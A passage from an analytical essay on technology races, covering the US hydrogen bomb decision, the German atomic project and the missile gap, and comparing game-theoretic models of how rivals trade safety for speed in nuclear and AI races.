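Some Americans called for preventive war, though Gentile notes that leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after a newspaper reported his offer to destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war in NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. They thought that many Americans would find it repugnant and that it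 probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. They instead recommended a rapid build-up of nuclear and conventional forces, because the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years.

In these years, the United States had both moral and practical reasons for restraint, so its record is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it could win quickly and easily.

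### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived an older American idea, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion larger with no obvious limit. Time's *The Atom* reports that on 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged an all-out effort to build the Super. Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

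The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, met at the end of October. It gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member supported such a programme. Six of the eight members present argued that the bomb "should never be produced", because it could kill so many civilians that it might become a weapon of genocide. They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally.

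They also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway. They thought it was by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have it within ten years, and that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. If Soviet forces ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The physics of explosions helps explain why they thought so. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area, and one with 100 times the energy destroys about 22 times the area. This matches the committee's figure of 20 to 100 times the area destroyed by an atomic bomb. Several smaller bombs could therefore destroy much of the area that one Super would, and the advisers were unsure which would cost less per unit of area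 destroyed.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the Super even more strongly but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because outsiders would probably detect a test. If another country broke its promise, American atomic bombs would still be enough for retaliation.

The committee recommended more effort on battlefield weapons, studies of how to make more bomb material and a programme to strengthen atomic bombs with small amounts of fusion fuel, so it was not proposing to slow American weapons work as a whole. Its members could accept coming second in hydrogen bombs partly because they expected America to stay far ahead in atomic ones.

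Strauss and his allies, including the physicist Edward Teller, thought the committee had misjudged Soviet intentions and the value of the weapon. They expected Stalin to build a hydrogen bomb whatever America did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have one while America did not, even if it was never used. The Soviet government could intimidate America's allies with it, and a surprise attack with a few hydrogen bombs might destroy many of the bombers meant to retaliate. On this argument, the number of atomic bombs America had mattered less than the number that would survive such an attack.

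The commission was divided and told Truman it could not settle the question. He appointed Lilienthal, Acheson (now secretary of state) and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, to advise him. On 31 January 1950 they met him for only a few minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said they could, he decided to go ahead. Their answer did not settle the dispute, because the committee had based its advice on the claim that America would be safe even if the Soviet Union succeeded.

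The original design for the Super proved unworkable. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel. The gap with the Soviet Union depends on which achievement is compared, as the table shows.

| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | America first by 49 months |
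| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | America first by about 37 months |
| First hydrogen bomb of this kind dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first by 6 months |

The American device Mike, tested in November 1952, exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but weighed dozens of tons and was not a usable weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and could be carried by an aircraft. The last row does not mean that the Soviet Union had taken the lead, because America tested deliverable two-stage bombs in the spring of 1954, more than two years before it dropped one from an aircraft.

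Both countries took serious risks in their tests. In March 1954 an American test was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout harmed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In November 1955 clouds forced a Soviet bomber to abandon a test and return with a live hydrogen bomb. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) describes the fear that a crash on the icy runway might cause a nuclear explosion and destroy the airfield and a nearby town. Two days later the test succeeded, but the blast killed a soldier and a small child.

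### Would the Soviet Union have held back too?

In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision, the Soviet Union assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to study a hydrogen bomb, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The atomic bomb was still the Soviet Union's highest priority. The 1948 assignment counts against the view that America began the hydrogen bomb race in January 1950.

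But the Soviet project was partly a reaction to what Moscow thought America was doing. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that Fuchs's reports on the Super were so elaborate that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own team. In fact the Americans had made little progress. If Stalin had known this, he might have felt less urgency, or he might have seen a chance to get ahead. To believe a public American renunciation of the Super, he would have had to discount the evidence from his own spies.

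Sakharov, who later became the best-known Soviet dissident, thought that American restraint would have failed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness and kept developing the bomb either way. Sakharov was well placed to know the mood of the programme, though as a young scientist he took no part in Stalin's decisions. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* likewise describes disarmament under Stalin as mainly a propaganda tool. This evidence makes it unlikely that Stalin would have kept a promise not to develop the bomb, at least before a test that outsiders could detect.

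America might still have been safe if it had waited. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. By a rough calculation, waiting might have put America six to 33 months behind the Soviet Union. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's decision. If America had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken as long, it would have tested a two-stage bomb in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. If it had started only after the Soviet two-stage test of November 1955, it would have been behind until about August 1958.

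This calculation assumes that Soviet progress would have been the same without American tests to follow, and that America would have done no preparatory research while it waited. Both assumptions probably make the delay look too long. By 1955 America would also have had a very large atomic arsenal. In November 1952 it had already tested a bomb without fusion fuel that was more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Such an arsenal would have removed much of the worry about retaliation, provided enough bombers survived a first attack. It would have done less to ease the fear that a Soviet lead would frighten American allies, because that depended on how people reacted, not only on how much damage each side could do.

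A ban on tests would have required less trust than a ban on research, because each side could have watched for the other's explosions from outside. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush suggested postponing the Mike test and proposing a test ban. Truman's government rejected the idea and carried out the test four months before Stalin died. In March 1954 the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned publicly that another world war would mean the end of civilisation. His fear might have made him more open to a test ban than Stalin, but by then both countries had tested bombs that used fusion, and the United States had never proposed one.

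## When a rival's position is misjudged

Mistakes like the Soviet one about American progress on the hydrogen bomb are common in technology races because rivals hide their work from each other. A government can be wrong about the present gap, for instance by believing that a rival has 35 missiles when it has four. It can also misjudge how fast the rival is advancing, and so how the gap will change, or what the rival intends, such as whether it wants the weapon at all. Each mistake takes different evidence to correct. Photographs, for example, can show how many missiles a country has, but much less about how many its leaders want.

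### How knowing the gap changes the risk of disaster

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance in the race is k = x − s. State i beats state j with probability

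e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the outcome is pure luck. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and 88 per cent of the time if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear.

The winner deploys the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

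What the states know can vary. With public information, both know both capabilities. With private information, each knows only its own, and with no information, neither knows even that. If D is the probability of disaster, then D(none) is never higher than D(private). The comparison between public and private information depends on decisiveness. For μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an illustration,

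D(public) < D(private) when m is below about 6, and
D(public) > D(private) when m is above about 6.

Rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities when luck matters a great deal, and safer not knowing when small advantages decide the race. The difference can be slight. For these values, the two risks are almost equal again, at about 49 per cent, if m is extremely large.

The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, is the easiest to work through. Suppose both states know the gap in capability, Δ.

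1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s.
3. The follower therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/η.
4. To stay ahead, the leader chooses s = Δ/η, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as η.

The probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/η, where Δ is the gap and η is the enmity, and it falls to zero once the gap is as large as the enmity. With private information, the leader cannot adjust to the gap, and the equilibrium formula reduces to s = x/(1 + η). The table compares the two cases for a leader with a capability of 1.2 and an enmity of 0.9.

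| Follower's capability | Gap | Risk of disaster if both know the gap | Risk if each knows only its own capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 89% | 37% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0% | 37% |

In the last row, the follower could overtake a fully careful leader only by cutting its own safety to less than 0.05. Winning that way would almost certainly end in disaster, so the follower prefers the 0.1 it gets if the leader wins safely. It therefore concedes, and the leader has no reason to cut its own safety. In the first row, the follower could overtake a fully careful leader while keeping its own safety at almost 0.9. The leader prevents this by cutting its safety to 0.11. In this example, learning the true gap lowers the risk only if the gap is larger than about 0.57.

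When luck matters more, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Much of the danger then comes from weak states that cannot see how far behind they are. They cut safety because they hope to win, and occasionally they do. Showing them the gap removes that hope and, with it, their reason to cut safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of close rivals learning each other's true position. President Eisenhower had given satellites little priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957, and America launched its own satellite less than four months later. Their examples of distant followers are countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have stayed out of a race they could not win. This example is weaker because such countries also gained technology and avoided sanctions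 by staying out.

The model has two limits as an explanation of history. First, capability stands for lasting resources, such as national income, and stays fixed during the race, so a rich country that only started late does not count as far behind. Second, the model allows for states that lack information but leaves out deception.

### The German atomic project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, remained in Germany during the war. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people on the Allied side believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. HistoryNet notes that the Germans had also quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in Norway that made heavy water, a form of water useful in some reactors. The New York Review of Books explains that the only use anyone could think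 of for heavy water was a uranium chain reaction. The inference was sound, but it implied a reactor, not necessarily a bomb.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He expected the American bombs a year after that. Compton had no intelligence reports on the German work and assumed that scientists as able as his own had reached the same conclusions.

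The two countries were at a similar stage until 1942, so Compton exaggerated the gap at the time, though not absurdly. He was more wrong about Germany's speed and intentions. In 1942, while American leaders were moving from research to full-scale production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody was likely to succeed in time for the war. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb*.

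This left German scientists with their own false picture of the race. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes the transcripts, in which the prisoners at first disbelieve the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante in America had bluffed the authorities. The Germans had overestimated how hard the bomb was to build, so they did not realize that their rival was years ahead.

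British intelligence had a good source in Germany, the scientific editor Paul Rosbaud, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow, and there was no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not accept this as final, because Germany might have enough uranium and its scientists had shown an early interest.

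Groves had already set up a mission called Alsos to find out how far Germany's atomic work had progressed. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientific work. Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe, questioned scientists, inspected laboratories and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 the team reached the university at Strasbourg, where the captured physicists refused to talk but had left their papers behind. Goudsmit concluded from the papers that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring, when Alsos seized the remaining German uranium and scientists.

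### Why the American project continued

Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because the German threat had disappeared. He later recalled that many of those who stayed told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and some said it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

By then the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. In February 1944 Secretary of War Stimson told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in a race early on. In September, two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. By this time the plants were largely complete, and some officials' post-war plans show that they hoped for a long-term advantage over the Soviet Union.

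This sequence complicates how Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case. They describe Teller's worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany. That uncertainty may explain the haste of 1942, but it cannot explain the haste before the first test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The more immediate deadline was President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

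The case fits their idea of decisiveness somewhat better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a greater effort would achieve. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and America began to spend heavily. But their main evidence for a safer attitude in the earlier years is that scientists were still publishing their results on fission. This shows that the scientists were not yet keeping secrets from Germany, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they worked.

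Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A correct judgement of Germany's prospects in 1940 might therefore have delayed the American project considerably. By late 1944, the same information led only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, to leave the project.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Sputnik followed in October. American analysts had expected a first Soviet ICBM force in 1960 or 1961, but they changed the date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. In a special estimate that December, the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy up to ten prototypes at first, 100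 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's own history of the affair, written by two of its officers.

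In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had carried out 15 tests since their previous meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 they had expected. They concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. Analysts lowered their forecasts in response, but not nearly enough. The table gives the number of launchers with ICBMs ready to fire, using figures that Parkinson and Potter collected.

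| Middle of | Agreed forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agreed forecast, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

As late as June 1961, the agreed US estimate of Soviet missiles already in place was at least twelve times too high. The United States feared it was behind, but it had about 40 ICBMs that year and was actually ahead.

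All three kinds of error were at work, and the one about intentions produced much of the rest. Nobody had found an operational missile outside the test range, so analysts could not base their estimate on a count of deployed missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the text of the February 1960 estimate, calls the judgement about Soviet goals its critical feature. Analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. They calculated, for example, that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would be very likely to do severe damage to American bomber bases. They then asked which purpose Soviet leaders had in mind and how fast the Soviet Union could build the missiles for it.

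The majority thought the Soviet Union wanted a substantial deterrent, with some ability to strike first if war seemed imminent, while the Air Force's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, thought it wanted decisive superiority. Neither guessed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build very few of their first type of missile, which Americans called the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The SS-6 worked well in tests and launched satellites, but its super-cold fuel could not remain in the missile for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Analysts saw the tests continue and assumed deployment would follow.

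The Soviet Union was thus visibly patient, but its rival interpreted every test as a sign of haste. It did rush its second missile, and in October 1960 a prototype exploded at the launch site. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces, and many of the engineers and soldiers who were working around the fuelled missile to meet a deadline.

### What the satellites showed

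Before 1960, analysts had found no Soviet missile bases. They could not tell whether none existed or they had looked in the wrong places, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force replied that the search was missing the evidence. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected bases, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

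The first film from a Corona satellite came back in August 1960. A flight in December photographed a missile base, and in the summer of 1961 better pictures identified two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and America, had meanwhile told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They justified the change, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), on the grounds that they now had good photographic coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, and that many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. With this coverage, the failure to find missiles was some evidence that few existed.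 The photographs also helped analysts predict growth, because a base takes many months to build and is visible during construction. The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91.

The same pictures confirmed American estimates that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe. Analysts had therefore been roughly right about the Soviet ability to build missiles in large numbers, but wrong about which missiles Soviet leaders wanted first.

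### American missiles after the gap disappeared

President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In March 1961, he asked Congress to speed up the missile submarine program and to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM housed in underground silos. The September estimate did not reverse these decisions. According to figures used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States went from 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Nearly all of that growth came after the government learned that the United States was ahead.

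In their draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. That is doubtful, at least for 1961, because the build-up continued after satellites revealed much of the truth that year. The published version instead considers whether America might have held back if Khrushchev had been able to prove his boasts. But when Sputnik proved Soviet capability in a neighbouring field, America sped up. It had the larger economy, so it had little reason to concede when it was only temporarily behind.

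Mistaken fears still had a lasting effect, because they helped start programmes that then gained contracts, bases and supporters. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. But another argument for the new missiles was that those in silos and submarines were hard to destroy in a surprise attack, which gave both sides less reason to strike first. That argument supports some of the build-up however many missiles the Soviets had, though it does not explain why the Air Force wanted more than 1,000 Minutemen.

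Exposing the truth also changed the behaviour of the Soviet Union, the real follower. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that America had the stronger nuclear force, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The next year he secretly sent medium-range missiles, of which he had plenty, to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. In either case, he did not concede when the wide gap became public, whereas the distant follower in the model does.

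### Who gains from overstating a rival

During the missile gap, each American service tended to make forecasts that suited its budget interests. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the 1960 forecasts for the middle of the following year. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, expected the Soviets to have 200. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50, and the CIA expected 150. Parkinson and Potter remark that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that year's estimate supported the services' short-term interests.

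Politicians outside the administration had a motive too. Senators Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy all wanted the presidency in 1960, and they used the gap to attack Eisenhower. He had some evidence against it from U-2 flights, which he could not reveal. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, brought the lower forecast to a Senate hearing in January 1960, the senators asked why the agency had changed its method, a question officials did not face when they raised an estimate.

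Overstatement can also come from inside a project. Compton's warnings in 1942 supported his request for faster work on his own bomb project, though there is no reason to think he was insincere. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength, hoping to win concessions without paying to build the missiles.

Self-interest explains less of the error than it seems to. In the forecasts of February 1960, even the Army and Navy expected about 140 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force's figure of 185 was within the agreed range. The true number was four. Rivalry between the services accounts for some of the difference between their forecasts, but the much larger error came from their shared belief that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing.

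### When understating a rival is the worse mistake

Groves reasoned that a German bomb would be so terrible that even a small chance of one justified hurrying. Whether he was right depends on how bad defeat would be compared with the dangers of haste. In the example with an enmity of 0.9, a leader that mistakes a gap of 0.95 for one of 0.1 cuts its safety to 0.11. Its expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.11, although it would have won without cutting safety. If it instead mistakes a gap of 0.1 for one of 0.95, it stays fully careful, and a follower that foresees this wins with a safety level of almost 0.9. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff falls only from 0.11 to 0.09.

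This result depends on the model's assumption that losing is never worse than the shared disaster. Few people in the Allied governments of 1942 would have accepted that assumption in a race against Hitler. If defeat means conquest, and the main cost of haste is money, it is safer to overestimate the rival's progress. This argument was much weaker by late 1944, when Germany had no bomb factories and would probably be defeated before it could build any.

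Haste during the missile gap was dangerous as well as expensive. Fear of a surprise attack led the Air Force to keep some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board. In January 1961 one of them broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But if the Soviet Union had really had 400 or 500 missiles and America had expected four, most American bombers might have been on the ground within range of those missiles.

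The time needed to recover from a mistake matters as much as its size. Britain's forecast in the mid-1930s that German air expansion would soon peak was harmful because aircraft factories take years to build. America's mistaken estimate of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb did less harm because America already had a large lead in bombs. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile deployment during the 1960s had usually been too low. The Soviet Union had between 205 and 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964, according to a State Department record, and an estimated 1,527 by October 1972, when America had 1,054. By then America had submarines and silos that could survive a first strike, so being overtaken in launcher numbers did not leave it defenceless.

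## How the gap changes the danger each side accepts

Two rivals that know exactly how far apart they are may still accept a high risk of disaster. In three models of races with a shared danger, each side chooses only how much safety to give up for speed. The models' results differ on whether a closing gap makes rivals more reckless, because the models use different assumptions about luck, learning and how finely a side can adjust its safety.

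### A leader that cuts safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has the same ingredients as the later one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, except that luck plays no part once capabilities and safety levels are set. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is again its probability of avoiding a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ.

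Enmity, η, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers defeat as bad as disaster.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level s follows the same rule as in the later model's case without luck, where Δ is the gap over the nearest follower:

s = Δ/η if the gap is smaller than the enmity, and s = 1 otherwise.

The leader gives up just enough safety to make overtaking unattractive. With an enmity of 0.8, it can keep its safety at 0.75 if the gap is 0.6, but has to cut it to 0.125 if the gap is 0.1.

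| Gap | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |

Narrowing the gap does not increase the danger here as long as the gap stays larger than the enmity. Below that point, the danger rises steadily until the teams are level, when the leader takes no precautions. The follower may be even more careless, but it never finishes first, so only the leader's precautions affect the danger.

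Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five reduces the average gap from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect that success would leave them worse off.

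### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They thought the second case was close to the AI research of 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
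|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing expects an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety by 0.1 would raise that chance by about five percentage points, but would also add a ten per cent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut.

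A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, since it would seldom win by being careful and so has little to lose. This seldom causes a disaster, though, because a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, strong teams also cut safety whenever they see a rival close behind. Making capabilities public therefore adds danger, because close races between strong teams are much more common than races in which every team is weak.

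The last row is an exception. Cutting safety matters more than capability there, and enmity is moderate, so teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar reversal when luck plays a large part.

### A follower that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which a follower can win, or cause a disaster, while still behind. Each of two states is at level 1, 2 or 3 in its knowledge of a technology and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. The most advanced version a state can build is also the one it understands least. At level 3 it has mastered the technology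 and can win without risk.

For example, a follower might be at level 1 and a leader at level 2, with odds in the range that Stafford and colleagues use in one chart. If the follower deploys, it has a 2 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The leader can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better, with a 12 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

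The follower's odds look terrible, but it may still take them. Count a disaster as a loss of 1, and let L be the loss the follower expects if it waits. A win saves it L, while a disaster costs it an extra 1 − L. It should therefore deploy if

0.02L > 0.11(1 − L),

which is true when L is above about 0.85. A follower reaches that point if it is almost sure to lose and considers defeat nearly as bad as the disaster. If each state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period, the model gives these results:

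| Enmity | Follower while behind | Leader while ahead | Overall risk of disaster with a gap | Overall risk when both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | waits | waits | 4% | 7% |
| 0.50 | waits | deploys the safer version | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | deploys | deploys the safer version | 44% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.16, the risk nearly doubles when the follower catches up, because level rivals deploy the technology sooner than they otherwise would. At 0.95, catching up cuts the risk from 44 to 7 per cent, because the former follower can reach the same capability more safely and no longer expects to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the most dangerous follower is a hostile one that is behind but still capable, since a follower with almost no chance of winning has no reason to take risks.

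The leader may also take more risk because of the follower. When the follower is taking large risks, each further period of the race gives it another chance to cause a disaster, so the leader has a reason to win quickly. This reason disappears if an accident harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case.

Safety improvements can also increase the overall risk. In another example, with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid the most powerful version if it has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the overall risk is about 4 per cent. If researchers cut that chance to 15 per cent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. These figures are for the safest stable outcome in each case, and rivals that fail to coordinate could face a higher risk.

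### Racing or pausing

Governments often have to choose between stopping and carrying on, with few options in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and co-authors, gives two states only the choice to pause or race. A state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence if it wins, and in return gains 0.15 on its rival. The preprint bases this risk on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. The surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not establish the 15 per cent figure.

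Four other numbers describe the race:

- Δ is the gap in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control, so a disaster is worth −C to both states.
- σ is technological uncertainty.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88 per cent. Roussel and co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formula, so σ measures the role of luck. The model also assumes that after a joint pause, one state eventually builds a superintelligence without any risk, which is optimistic about what extra time can achieve.

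An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. There are four possibilities:

- Both pause, and this is the only stable outcome (the preprint calls this "Safe Harmony").
- Both race, and this is the only stable outcome ("Preemption").
- There is a trust problem, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Each state prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to ("Trust").
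- The leader pauses while the follower races ("Subversion").

The table shows how high the cost C must be for each outcome, calculated from the preprint's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Gap | Both race | Trust problem | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
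| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | never | never | below 4.1 | above 4.1 |

The trust problem occurs only when the gap between the states is small. As the gap grows, the leader becomes confident enough to pause regardless of what the follower does, so the outcome depends on whether the follower also pauses. At very large gaps, the follower pauses only if the cost is above about 4.2.

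A disaster has to be worse to deter a follower that is far behind than a state that is level with its rival, because racing exposes a state to its own 15 per cent risk only if it wins. If the states are level and the other one pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Most of those victories would have come safely without racing, so racing adds risk to them. A follower that is 0.2 behind raises its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, so it has few safe victories to put at risk.

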